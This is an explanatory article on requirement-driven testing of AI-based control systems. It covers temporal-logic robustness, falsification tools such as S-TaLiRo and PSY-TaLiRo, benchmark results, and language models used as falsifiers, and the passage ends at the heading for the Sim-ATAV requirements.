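# Formal Verification Toolkits for AI-Based Systems and Requirement-Driven Testing

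## Learned components, temporal-logic requirements and the search for violations

Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. Over the past decade, researchers have tried to apply it to machines with learned components (usually neural networks), whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. Examples include a car that detects pedestrians with a camera and an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. Complete proofs are rarely feasible for such machines, so much of the work is requirement-driven testing. An engineer writes the requirement as a formula, a simulator runs the machine, and a program searches for a situation that makes the formula false. Two tools for this are S-TaLiRo, a Matlab toolbox, and VerifAI, which works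 with the scene-description language Scenic.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to check. The verifier reports either that the property holds, sometimes with a proof, or that it does not, usually with a counterexample (a concrete run that violates the property). The paper also counts simulation-based searches as verification if a formal specification guides them.

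An engineer can usually write down all three inputs for a device driver, but for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables of the environment that matter. The traditional remedy is to let the environment do anything that a few constraints permit. In traffic, this makes the verifier report a great many failures that no real road would produce. Environment modelling is the first of five challenges in the paper. The others are specifying what a learned component should do, modelling a network that has a great many parameters and may go on learning, building search and proof engines that can handle such models, and designing systems that are correct from the start.

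### The closed loop

A camera-guided vehicle operates in a closed loop, meaning that what it does changes what it senses next. The perception system, typically a neural network, estimates from each camera image where other cars and pedestrians are. A planner uses those estimates to choose a short-term path, and a controller turns the path into steering, accelerator and brake commands. The commands act on the plant, the control engineer's term for the physical system being controlled, which here is the vehicle with its mass, tyres and engine. As the vehicle moves through its environment of roads, weather and other road users, the camera records a new image and the cycle repeats. Some designs merge the stages into a single network that turns images into commands.

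The closed loop makes it hard to infer the car's behaviour from the network's accuracy. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, point out that closed-loop systems are designed to tolerate errors, so an altered image that fools a classifier may not affect how the car drives. A missed detection in one frame does little harm if the next frame corrects it. The car's own manoeuvres may also cause the perception error that matters, because a hard turn changes what a roof-mounted sensor can detect.

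### Why the requirement applies to the whole system

Nobody knows how to write a specification of what the perception network should compute, so the network cannot be verified by checking it against one. The specification would have to be a formula over pixels. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers, and the formula would have to be true of exactly those lists that show a pedestrian, including one in a raincoat, at dusk, half hidden by a van. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) examines defining a pedestrian by body parts, but "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head" have no definitions in pixels either. The paper calls this the grounding problem.

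Perception can still be partially specified. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, gives the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which lets a program discard some false detections. The standard implicitly assumes that every function is fully specified, which does not hold for perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) concludes that perception is therefore not fully verifiable and that tests of it are generally incomplete.

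Researchers who verify networks in isolation have no precise definition of the set of realistic images, so they usually specify small regions around the training images, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes. A proof of this kind covers slightly altered copies of those images, but not a pedestrian unlike any in the training set. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) makes the more ambitious proposal of using a second network, trained to recognise stop signs, as the definition of a stop sign. The property then becomes a constraint on the inputs and outputs of both networks. This is workable, but any mistake the second network makes becomes part of the definition.

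Seshia and colleagues suggest that engineers specify the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system rather than write an exact specification for the learned component. For example, the specification could require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This can be checked from positions and a distance threshold, without analysing pixels. In simulation, the positions are already known because the simulator places the objects.

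Stating the requirement for the whole car replaces a formula that nobody can write with one that fits on a line. However, a violation then shows that something in the loop went wrong without showing which part, and every result depends on how well the simulator models the vehicle and its surroundings.

### Requirements about signals over time

The minimum-distance rule applies in the same way at every instant, but other requirements involve order and delay. Temporal logics are formal languages for expressing such requirements. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. These operators have no time limits, so "eventually" may be arbitrarily far off. Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to them. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal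 temporal logic (STL), which extends MTL with numerical predicates for continuous signals.

A predicate is the smallest piece of a formula. It compares some function of the signals with a constant, as in "distance < 7". The words "and", "or", "not" and "implies" combine predicates in the ordinary way. The temporal operators carry an interval [a, b], counted from the present moment:

- always[a,b] φ, in symbols □[a,b] φ, is true if φ holds at every moment between a and b time units from now.
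- eventually[a,b] φ, or ◇[a,b] φ, is true if φ holds at some moment in that interval.
- φ until[a,b] ψ, or φ U[a,b] ψ, is true if ψ holds at some moment in the interval and φ holds at every moment before it.

An operator without an interval applies to the rest of the run. The formula □((y ≤ −10) → ◇[0,2](y ≥ 10)), from Tuncali and colleagues, requires y to reach 10 or more within two time units whenever it is at −10 or lower. Operators can also be nested, as in Maler and Ničković's stabilisation requirement for a signal x. The absolute value of x must always be less than 6 and, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. The second half needs an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always", but an engineer can still restate it in English.

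The labels MTL and STL overlap in practice, and the operators are much the same in both. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) states its requirements in MTL, while Tuncali's team, which also includes Fainekos, uses STL.

### Robustness

A trace is the time-stamped record of a system's signals during one run. A formula is either true or false of a trace, and for a tester that is too coarse. A car that passes a pedestrian with three metres to spare and a car that passes with three centimetres to spare both satisfy "no collision", yet the second run is much closer to a failure. Robustness replaces the verdict with a number. It is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it, and its size is the margin. (Researchers on neural networks use the same word for a network's resistance to altered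 inputs, which is a different thing.)

The calculation starts with the predicates, each of which is true on some set of signal values. A predicate's robustness is the signed distance from the current value to the edge of that set, positive inside and negative outside. For "distance < 7", a reading of 4 gives 3 and a reading of 9 gives −2. The remaining rules use these values to compute the robustness of larger formulas.

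| Formula | Robustness at time t |
| --- | --- |
| not φ | the robustness of φ with its sign changed |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always[a,b] φ | the minimum of φ's robustness from t+a to t+b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | the maximum of φ's robustness from t+a to t+b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | for each moment in the interval, the smaller of ψ's value there and φ's lowest value before it; then the largest of these results |

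"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of B's robustness and the negative of A's. "Always" takes the minimum over the run because a single violation breaks the requirement, while "eventually" takes the maximum because a single moment of satisfaction is enough. The robustness of the minimum-distance rule is therefore the smallest value of distance minus threshold over the run. *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) uses this example to show how a logical requirement becomes a cost function.

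Tuncali and colleagues also explain the number geometrically, as the radius of a neighbourhood around the trace in which every other trace gets the same verdict. When the number is exactly zero, its sign does not determine the verdict.

### An example by hand

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and a simulator records distance and speed once a second for four seconds. The requirement is that whenever the distance is below 7 metres, the speed falls below 3 metres per second within 2 seconds:

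always ( distance < 7 → eventually[0,2] speed < 3 )

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance (m) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Speed (m/s) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| not (distance < 7): distance − 7 | 5 | 2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| speed < 3: 3 − speed | −5 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| eventually[0,2] speed < 3 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the whole implication | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

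At 0 and 1 seconds the car is more than 7 metres away, so the implication holds with margins of 5 and 2 whatever the speed. At 2 seconds the distance is 6 metres, so the condition applies. The window covers the samples at 2, 3 and 4 seconds, where the speed margins are −3, −1 and 1, and "eventually" takes the largest, 1. The outer "always" takes the minimum of the bottom row, so the robustness of the trace is 1. The car meets the requirement because its speed at 4 seconds is 1 metre per second under the limit.

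The robustness value depends on the units because it is the minimum over margins in metres and margins in metres per second. With speed in kilometres per hour, the speed margin of 1 becomes 3.6, so the minimum is now the distance margin of 2 at 1 second. The robustness rises from 1 to 2, but its sign stays the same. Anyone who uses robustness to rank runs first has to decide what speed margin counts as equal to a distance margin of one metre.

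The windows that open at 3 and 4 seconds extend to 5 and 6 seconds, where the trace has no samples. The rule of Tuncali and colleagues takes the maximum only over samples that exist, which gives the values in the last two columns. The missing samples do not affect the overall minimum here, because they could only raise the maxima of those two windows, and the complete window that opens at 2 seconds already sets the minimum at 1.

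If the recording had stopped at 3 seconds, the same rule would have given −1, an apparent violation, although the car still had a second to slow down. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, handle unfinished traces by computing an interval from the lowest to the highest robustness that any continuation could produce. For the shortened trace, the interval runs from −1 to 2, if one checks the first four moments and assumes that speed cannot be negative. The trace therefore fails on a strong reading, which counts a requirement as satisfied only when the lower end is positive, but passes on a weak reading, which counts it as violated only when the upper end is negative. The interval also lets a simulator stop as soon as the verdict is certain, which saved 10 to 20 per cent of simulation time in most of the team's experiments.

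### Falsification as minimisation

Falsification is the search for a run that violates a requirement. With robustness available, it becomes a problem of minimisation. The simulator acts as a function that takes three kinds of choice and returns a trace. Initial conditions are the starting positions and speeds. Parameters stay fixed during a run, such as the light intensity or the model of the car ahead. Input signals vary during the run, such as another driver's acceleration. Falsification is then the task

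minimise robustness( φ, simulate( initial conditions, parameters, inputs ) )

and any choice with a result below zero is a counterexample. A program picks a set of values, runs the simulator, computes the robustness of the trace and uses the result to decide what to try next. It needs no access to the weights of the network and no equations for the vehicle, only the ability to run the simulation. This is the main reason that the method copes with learned components.

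Tuncali and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car on adaptive cruise control behind another car. The search varies the leading car's acceleration, between −1 and 1, and its driving mode, normal or sport, at 201 sample times. The requirement is that the gap always stays above zero after 5 time units. One trace has a robustness of −1.0841, with the worst moment at time 5.2446, and the negative value means that the trace violates the requirement. The team then fixed the starting positions and the mode, and let the acceleration change linearly from one value at time 0 to another at time 10. With only those two values to search over, the robustness can be plotted as a map, on which every point with a value below zero is a counterexample.

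Every user of these tools must make a choice like the reduction from 201 samples to two numbers. Engineers specify control points, the times at which the optimiser may set the input, and the tool interpolates between them. *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, by Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, explains that many control points make the search space too large to explore well, but with few, the tool cannot produce the shape of input that would have triggered the failure.

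Robustness can also be hard to minimize when a requirement depends on a true-or-false condition inside the model. It may be flat over wide regions, with failures only in narrow valleys, so a search that accepts only lower values stalls. The same team's program keeps a list of inputs it has tried, occasionally accepts a worse one, and restarts from random points when progress stops.

When a search finds no violation, Abbas and colleagues still report the least robust run it found, which shows designers where the safety margin is thinnest. They recommend the search even for properties already proved.

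### Why no general algorithm exists

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer to every instance in finite time. Some verification problems are undecidable even for systems without neural networks. One is whether a hybrid automaton, a model that combines continuous motion with discrete switches such as gear changes, ever enters a set of bad states.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that a neural-network controller is enough to make reachability undecidable, even when the plant is trivial. Their proof uses the two-counter machine, a very simple kind of computer. Its program is a list of numbered lines, each of which adds one to a counter, subtracts one, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it ever stops.

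The construction turns any two-counter program into a network with three inputs: the current line number and the two counter values. For every line except the stopping line, a small group of neurons checks whether the line number matches. The group that matches carries out its instruction, and the others pass the values through unchanged. The three outputs are the state of the machine one step later. The plant feeds these outputs back as the next inputs, so each trip around the loop executes one line of the program. If the bad state is defined as being at the stopping line, the loop reaches it exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could verify every such loop could therefore decide whether any given two-counter program stops, which is impossible. Six hidden layers are enough, and a variant needs only a single wide one.

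The theorem depends on counters that can grow without limit and on runs of any length, so a thirty-second test is an easier problem. For networks with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero) and plants with simple enough geometry, an algorithm can compute exactly which states are reachable after a given number of steps. If the algorithm checks one step after another, it will eventually find a bad state if one is reachable, but will run forever if none is. Such a problem is called semi-decidable.

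Deciding whether a violation exists still takes a lot of computation, even for short runs. The corresponding question for one pass through a ReLU network, with no loop, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all instances. Checking every case is also impractical. In the cruise-control example, the driving mode alone has two settings at each of 201 sample times, which allows about 3 × 10^60 schedules.

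A search therefore covers only a tiny fraction of the possible runs, and even if every run it tries has positive robustness, the requirement may still fail for an untested input. Ruling that out requires knowing how sharply the robustness can change. If it can change by at most L per unit of input, a run with robustness r shows that the requirement holds for every input within a distance of r/L. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that samples densely and estimates L. The number of samples it needs grows very quickly with the number of inputs, and L is not known for a full driving simulator. A search that finds no violation also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the optimiser chose its tests for their difficulty and not for how often they occur on the road. If the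 search was long, it may give an engineer some confidence, but it does not prove that the requirement holds.

### Three kinds of evidence

Work in this field produces three kinds of evidence: counterexamples, statistical guarantees and proofs about a model. A counterexample shows that the simulated system can fail, and anyone with the simulator can replay it, but it does not show how often such failures happen, and the real machine may behave differently. A statistical guarantee bounds the probability of failure, with a stated confidence, for tests drawn at random from a stated distribution. More runs allow a tighter bound. Rare failures remain possible, and the guarantee no longer holds if real traffic does not follow the distribution. A proof about a model covers every behaviour the model allows. It usually relies on a sound over-approximation, which is a computed set that contains all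 of those behaviours and possibly others. If no behaviour in this set reaches a bad state, the model is safe. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the model may not allow that behaviour. The proof does not cover anything the model leaves out, such as glare on a lens.

Manganaris and colleagues survey the progress made on these proofs. Methods that approximate the continuous world with a finite grid of states can handle very general temporal formulas, but the grid grows explosively and the approximation is seldom realistic. Reachability tools such as CORA, JuliaReach and NNV propagate a whole set of states through the network and the plant, step by step. They mostly prove requirements of the form "reach this region and avoid that one". Early versions enclosed the network's outputs in boxes, whose excess volume compounded at each step until the enclosure was too loose to prove much.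 Later versions approximate the network by polynomials or use better-fitting shapes. They still need an accurate, deterministic model of the system, and they have mostly succeeded in small simulated settings with quadrotors or simplified cars.

Barrier functions scale better. A barrier function assigns a number to every state so that a system starting in a state with a negative value can never reach one with a positive value, which certifies that the system stays within a safe region. Researchers now often train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. Training does not ensure that the network has this property in every state, so a separate solver has to check the network.

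The survey covers statistical methods only briefly. One example applies Bayesian inference to recorded trajectories and a partly unknown model to estimate the probability that a system satisfies an STL formula.

Manganaris and colleagues place falsification outside this ranking of proof methods. Falsification gives no assurance when it finds no violation, but it requires far fewer assumptions about the network and the model, and it scales better to realistic systems. They also list specifying the requirements as an open problem. Programs that infer a formula from recorded behaviour cannot yet search the full grammar of STL, so a person usually still has to write the requirement.

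## S-TaLiRo: searching control models for requirement violations

The S-TaLiRo toolbox searches control models for runs that violate a requirement. A control model simulates a machine together with the software that controls it, such as a car's engine, gearbox and gear-shift logic. Engineers in the car and aircraft industries often build these models as block diagrams in Simulink, a Matlab environment, and use its companion, Stateflow, for the parts that switch between modes, such as gears. S-TaLiRo's early test cases contained no neural networks, but the same search works on learned components.

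The user supplies a Simulink diagram or a Matlab function, a requirement in MTL, and the permitted ranges of the initial conditions and input signals. If the search finds a violation, S-TaLiRo returns the trace, which the engineer can examine in Simulink. If the search runs out of time, S-TaLiRo returns the trace with the lowest robustness found.

*S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) demonstrates the toolbox on a heating model in which ten rooms share four heaters. The positions of the heaters and their on/off settings give 3,360 combinations. The requirement sets minimum temperatures of between 13 and 14.5 degrees, depending on the room. S-TaLiRo varied the ten starting temperatures and one input signal, and found a trace with a robustness of −0.429, in which the temperatures went about 0.4 degrees outside the permitted range.

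### One iteration

Abbas and colleagues apply S-TaLiRo to an automatic transmission, using a model adapted from one of Simulink's own demonstrations. The only input is the throttle, which can take any value from 0 (closed) to 100 (fully open) at each moment of a 30-second run. The outputs are road speed and engine speed. The requirement is that road speed always stays below 120 km/h or engine speed always stays below 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm):

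¬( ◇(road speed ≥ 120) ∧ ◇(engine speed ≥ 4500) )

To violate it, a run has to reach both limits, though not necessarily at the same moment. Each iteration of the search has four steps:

1. The optimiser chooses seven numbers between 0 and 100, one for each control point.
2. S-TaLiRo turns them into a throttle signal by holding each value for a seventh of the run.
3. Simulink runs the model with this signal and returns a trace.
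4. S-TaLiRo computes the robustness of the trace, and the optimiser uses it to choose the next seven numbers.

One such search took 41 simulations to find a violation. The model has only 69 blocks, but the proof tools of the time could not handle it because of its look-up tables and switching conditions.

Users can also join the control points with straight lines or smooth curves, but they still have to choose the number of points. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Sedwards and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that doesn't fix the level of detail in advance. It builds the input one segment at a time, starting with coarse choices, such as the minimum and maximum of the range. As these run out, it tries the midpoint, the quarter points and so on. It drops a partial input as soon as no continuation could violate the requirement. On standard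 benchmarks, it found violations faster and more reliably than the best existing methods.

### Simulated annealing

To choose the next input, Abbas and colleagues use a form of simulated annealing, a random walk that mostly moves towards lower robustness but sometimes moves the other way. Suppose the walk is at an input x with robustness f(x). The program picks a random direction and works out how far it can go before a control point leaves its range. It then picks a new input x′ on that line, usually near x, and simulates it. If f(x′) is no higher than f(x), the walk moves to x′. If it is higher, the walk still moves there with probability

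exp( −β ( f(x′) − f(x) ) )

and otherwise stays at x and tries again.

With β = 0.5 and a current robustness of 20, for example, the walk accepts a proposal that scores 22 with a probability of 37 per cent, and one that scores 30 with a probability of 0.7 per cent. Accepting some increases lets the walk escape from a local minimum, where every small change raises the robustness although a violation exists elsewhere. A larger β makes the walk accept increases less often. In textbook annealing, β rises steadily, so the walk explores widely at first and accepts fewer increases later. Abbas and colleagues instead adjust β during the search so that the walk accepts about half of the proposals. In the long run, the walk visits inputs with low robustness most often, but reaching that point may take far more simulations than any test budget allows.

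Annapureddy and colleagues also include ant-colony search. Like cross-entropy search, it works with batches of inputs instead of a single walk. In ant-colony search, good results make later samples more likely to use similar values, much as scent trails guide ants. Cross-entropy search fits a probability distribution to the best inputs of each batch and draws the next batch from it.

### Success rates against uniform sampling

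Uniform sampling picks every input at random, regardless of earlier results. Abbas and colleagues compared it with annealing on eight requirements for the transmission. They ran 100 searches per method for each requirement, with up to 1,000 simulations per search.

| Requirement | Annealing: searches that found a violation | Uniform sampling: searches that found a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeds, 1 (the formula above) | 97 | 100 |
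| Speeds, 2 | 96 | 100 |
| Speeds, 3 | 51 | 0 |
| Speeds, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Speeds, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gear-shift logic, 1 | 93 | 86 |
| Gear-shift logic, 2 | 94 | 55 |
| Gear-shift logic, 3 | 0 | 0 |

On the easy requirements, uniform sampling did slightly better, apparently because annealing sometimes got stuck in a local minimum. The team did not use restarts, which might have helped. Uniform sampling was also faster on the first formula, averaging 3 seconds per search against 11 for annealing. Annealing was clearly better on the third speed requirement, where uniform sampling never succeeded. Where neither method found a violation, there may have been none. The team recommends uniform sampling early in a design, when faults are plentiful, and annealing once the design has matured.

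The gear-shift requirements involve modes such as "shifting up", and modes have no obvious numerical distance between them. The team therefore scores each trace with a pair of numbers. The first is the number of mode switches that separate the trace from a violation. The second is a distance in the continuous signals, used to compare traces only when their first numbers are equal. In a fuller version, the second number also measures how close the signals are to triggering the next switch.

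### Parameter mining

Sometimes an engineer knows the form of a requirement but not what number to put in it. Parameter mining leaves the number open and searches for the value at which the requirement starts to fail. Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015), in *Using S-TaLiRo on Industrial Size Automotive Models*, use it on needless gear changes, in which a transmission drops from second gear to first and soon returns to second. The requirement forbids a return within τ seconds:

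always ( (gear 2 and next gear 1) → always(0,τ] not gear 2 )

Here "next" refers to the next sample of the trace. A run that returns to second gear after half a second violates the formula for τ = 0.5 and for every larger τ. Mining therefore means finding the smallest τ for which some run violates the formula. On a simplified powertrain model from Ford, S-TaLiRo lowered τ to 0.4273 seconds in about 300 tests, so the requirement fails for that value and every larger one. Whether it also fails for smaller values is unknown, because a better search might find a quicker return.

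Hoxha and colleagues then tested a commercial engine model with 56 visible state variables and some components whose workings they could not inspect. They searched over 34 variables: 14 for the throttle, 14 for the brake and 6 for the slope of the road. Annealing on ordinary robustness did no better than uniform sampling, because the requirement concerns only gears, and the gears respond to the throttle with a delay. Annealing on the pair of numbers worked better, once they had approximated the conditions for changing gear. With τ set to 3, the search found a violation after 51 tests and about 29 minutes, in a run that stayed in first gear for only 2.81 seconds. Mining lowered the threshold to 1.68 seconds.

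The team also added the time spent in the current gear to the model as an extra signal and rewrote the formula so that the score measured this time directly. The mined threshold fell to 1.29 seconds, although the engine was the same. A mined threshold is thus only an upper bound on the true one, and how tight it is depends partly on how the engineer writes the formula.

### The scaling problem

Consider a stricter version of the transmission requirement, in which both limits must hold:

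always ( road speed < 120 and engine speed < 4500 )

Suppose a run peaks at 100 km/h and 4,470 rpm, which leaves margins of 20 and 30. "And" takes the smaller margin, so the robustness is 20. The search therefore follows road speed, which is 17 per cent below its limit, although engine speed is within 1 per cent of its own. If the next input raises the peak engine speed to 4,479 rpm, the robustness doesn't change. An input that produces peaks of 101 km/h and 3,000 rpm scores 19, which counts as an improvement even though it is much further from a violation. "Or" takes the larger margin, so engine speed tends to mask road speed instead.

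The simplest remedy is normalisation, which divides each margin by a typical size for that signal, such as its limit. Another is the additive semantics that Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020) test in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*. For two positive margins x and y, this semantics replaces the minimum with 1/(1/x + 1/y), the formula for resistors in parallel. The table applies each rule to the peak margins of the three runs. The search would favour the run with the lowest score.

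| Peaks | Margins | Standard robustness | Normalised | Additive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 km/h, 4,470 rpm | 20 and 30 | 20 | 0.007 | 12.0 |
| 100 km/h, 4,479 rpm | 20 and 21 | 20 | 0.005 | 10.2 |
| 101 km/h, 3,000 rpm | 19 and 1,500 | 19 | 0.158 | 18.8 |

Both remedies favour the run at 4,479 rpm. Normalisation requires someone to choose the scales, and the minimum still reflects only one signal at a time. The additive score responds to both signals but still depends on their units. If engine speed is measured in revolutions per hour, the first run's margin of 30 becomes 1,800 and its additive score rises to 19.8, so engine speed barely affects the score.

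The additive version of "always" also combines every moment of a run, not just the worst one. A run with two near misses then scores lower than a run with one, which is usually what a tester wants. But a run that comes extremely close to failing can score high if the rest of it is very safe.

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues compared the two semantics on the transmission model, using simulated annealing with up to 1,000 simulations per search. As a baseline, they used a score that shows only whether the requirement holds, which makes the search essentially random. The table shows how many searches out of 20 found a violation.

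| Requirement | Standard | Additive | True/false only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engine speed reaches 2,000 within 40 s | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| Road speed stays at or below 85 for 10 s, or engine speed eventually reaches 4,500 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| For 20 s, engine speed is below 3,500 whenever the car is in fourth gear with the throttle between 45 and 50 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| After entering any gear, the car stays in it for 1 s | 12 | 4 | 13 |

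The second and third requirements mix signals with different units, and the additive semantics did better on both. Its lead on the second disappeared when the team extended the 10 seconds to 12. Both semantics then succeeded in every search, and the standard one needed fewer simulations. On the last requirement, the additive semantics did much worse than random testing. The team also built a small artificial system in which robustness leads the search away from the violation. In its hardest setting, the true/false score succeeded in all 20 searches, while the two numerical scores succeeded in 3 each. The team concludes that the best choice depends on both the model and the formula and is hard to make in advance.

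A third remedy treats each conjunct (each part joined by "and") separately. Breaking either speed limit violates the requirement, so a program can search for each violation separately, without comparing km/h with rpm. It must then divide the simulations between the searches. In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) do this with a bandit algorithm, which favours the conjunct on which the search has made more progress. In their experiments, the method coped well with changes of scale and outperformed a leading falsification tool.

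### PSY-TaLiRo, Breach and the ARCH-COMP competition

In *PSY-TaLiRo*, Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues (2021) present a Python version of the toolbox, which they built because robotics researchers increasingly work in Python. Users can swap the system under test, the robustness monitor or the optimiser without changing the rest. The system can be any function that takes inputs and returns a time-stamped trace, so the toolbox can test a Simulink model, a flight simulator or physical hardware. The team used it to test PX4, autopilot software for small drones, against requirements such as staying out of exclusion zones. The search can stop at the first violation (falsification mode) or continue until it has used up its simulations (minimisation mode), which can find a worse violation.

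Breach is another Matlab toolbox for the same task, with requirements in STL. Annapureddy and colleagues reported in 2011 that it could compute robustness but not yet falsify arbitrary Simulink models. By 2020 it could, and Lidén Eddeland and colleagues ran their experiments in it. They also wrote a program that translates requirements drawn as Simulink diagrams into STL. The program made it possible at Volvo to run falsification continuously on models of an electric car's motor and battery, each with more than 18,000 blocks.

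Falsification tools compete each year in ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification software. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, covers the latest round. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) lists the best tool on each of 21 requirements in the 2025 round. Every tool had ten searches per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per search. The competition compares numbers of simulations rather than running times because the teams use different computers.

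The eight entries included uniform sampling, but neither Breach nor the original S-TaLiRo. PSY-TaLiRo entered using a form of Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the robustness from earlier runs and uses it to choose the next input. It was not the best on any of the 21 requirements, while a newer tool, FReaK, led on 20. FReaK fits a simplified linear model to the simulations, calculates which input should give the lowest robustness in that model, and tries it in the real simulator. It often needed fewer than ten simulations.

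Many of these benchmarks are not very hard. Uniform sampling found a violation in all ten searches for 12 of the 21 requirements. For one of those 12, which concerns a line of cars chasing each other, it needed an average of 28.5 simulations, compared with 31.4 for ARIsTEO, the best of the other entries.

### Language models as falsifiers

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tested whether a large language model could replace the optimiser. They built their program, LLM-Falsifier, on PSY-TaLiRo. At each step, the language model receives a prompt and returns values for the control points. PSY-TaLiRo simulates that input and adds the result to the next prompt. The prompt contains the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the last ten attempts. Each attempt is accompanied by its robustness, some output values and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness.

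The main experiment used gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and limited each search to 100 simulations to save money. The model beat the best 2025 tool on 12 of the 21 requirements and tied with it on two. On six requirements, it found a violation with its first input in all ten searches. An ordinary optimiser could do that only by luck, because it has no information before the first simulation.

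One of the six requires the car in the transmission model to stay at or below 120 km/h for the first 20 seconds. Full throttle with no braking barely breaks the limit, at 120.2 km/h. With full throttle at only the first three of seven control points, and none after that, the car peaks at 119.6 km/h within the 20 seconds. Violations therefore probably occupy a tiny part of the search space, which would explain why uniform sampling never found one. A language model can try inputs from that part first, using general knowledge of what a throttle does. The team could not read gpt-5-mini's full reasoning, but an open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

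The table shows the average number of simulations in successful searches. All ten searches succeeded unless it says otherwise.

| Requirement | Best 2025 tool | gpt-5-mini | Uniform sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transmission, speed limit (AT1) | 4.8 | 1.0 | none succeeded |
| Transmission, road speed when engine speed stays low (AT6b) | 6.2 | 4.7 | 251.3 |
| Transmission, gear changes (AT51) | 8.7 | none succeeded | 923.0 (1 of 10) |
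| Chasing cars (CC4) | 176.7 | 58.6 (5 of 10) | none succeeded |
| Neural-network controller (NN) | 2.0 | 97.0 (1 of 10) | 38.6 |
| Neural-network controller (NNβ) | 30.9 | none succeeded | none succeeded |
| Neural-network controller (NNx) | 192.3 | 1.0 | none succeeded |
| Steam condenser with neural-network controller (SC) | 45.1 | none succeeded | none succeeded |

Four of the 21 requirements concern neural-network controllers, and the language model did poorly on all of them except NNx. On NN, uniform sampling did far better. Some of the language model's failures may be due to its limit of 100 simulations, since the other methods had 1,500. On the gear requirements, robustness takes the same few values across many inputs, so the language model gets little feedback.

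The team also measured how much the extra information helps, using a smaller and cheaper model, gpt-5-nano. Given only unnamed numbers and their scores, the model found a violation of the speed limit in nine of ten searches, after an average of 25.2 simulations. With the formula and signal names added, it found one in all ten, after an average of 1.4. On AT6b, the full prompt raised the success rate from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10 and cut the average from 60.2 simulations to 9.3. But on one chasing-cars requirement, the model succeeded in all ten searches with only the numbers and in seven with the full prompt.

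These results suggest that the advantage comes largely from what the language model learned about cars and aircraft in training, and it may shrink for systems whose signals have uninformative names. The benchmarks are also public, so the training data may have included them. The stronger models in the study generally needed fewer simulations, and more recent models might need even fewer.

With gpt-5-mini, each iteration on the transmission model took 82 seconds on average, and the experiments cost about $100 in total. The method therefore makes most sense when each simulation is slow or expensive.

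## Sim-ATAV: five written requirements for a simulated self-driving car

Sim-ATAV (Simulation-based Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles) applies the S-TaLiRo search to a simulated car that uses a camera and a neural network for perception. Researchers at Arizona State University and Toyota released it as an add-on to S-TaLiRo. In their 2019 study, Tuncali and colleagues write five requirements for the car, R1 to R5, first in English and then in STL. The requirements cover crashes, sensor errors and passenger comfort.

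The car drives in Webots, an open-source robotics simulator. As Tuncali (2019) explains in *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV*, the user writes a script that lists the roads, vehicles and pedestrians in the scene and the signals to record. A supervisor program inside Webots builds the scene, runs it and sends back the trace. S-TaLiRo calls the script repeatedly with new parameter values and scores each trace.

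The car has a front camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The camera images go to SqueezeDet, a small neural network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. Its developers trained it on real road images, and Tuncali's team trained it further on images from Webots. Simple rules then combine the sensor data, taking each object's type from the camera and its position from the lidar or radar. The car predicts each object's path by assuming that its speed and rate of turn stay constant, and brakes harder when the risk of a collision is higher. The team kept this software simple because they wanted to evaluate a testing method, not a real car design.

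### The requirements in words and in STL
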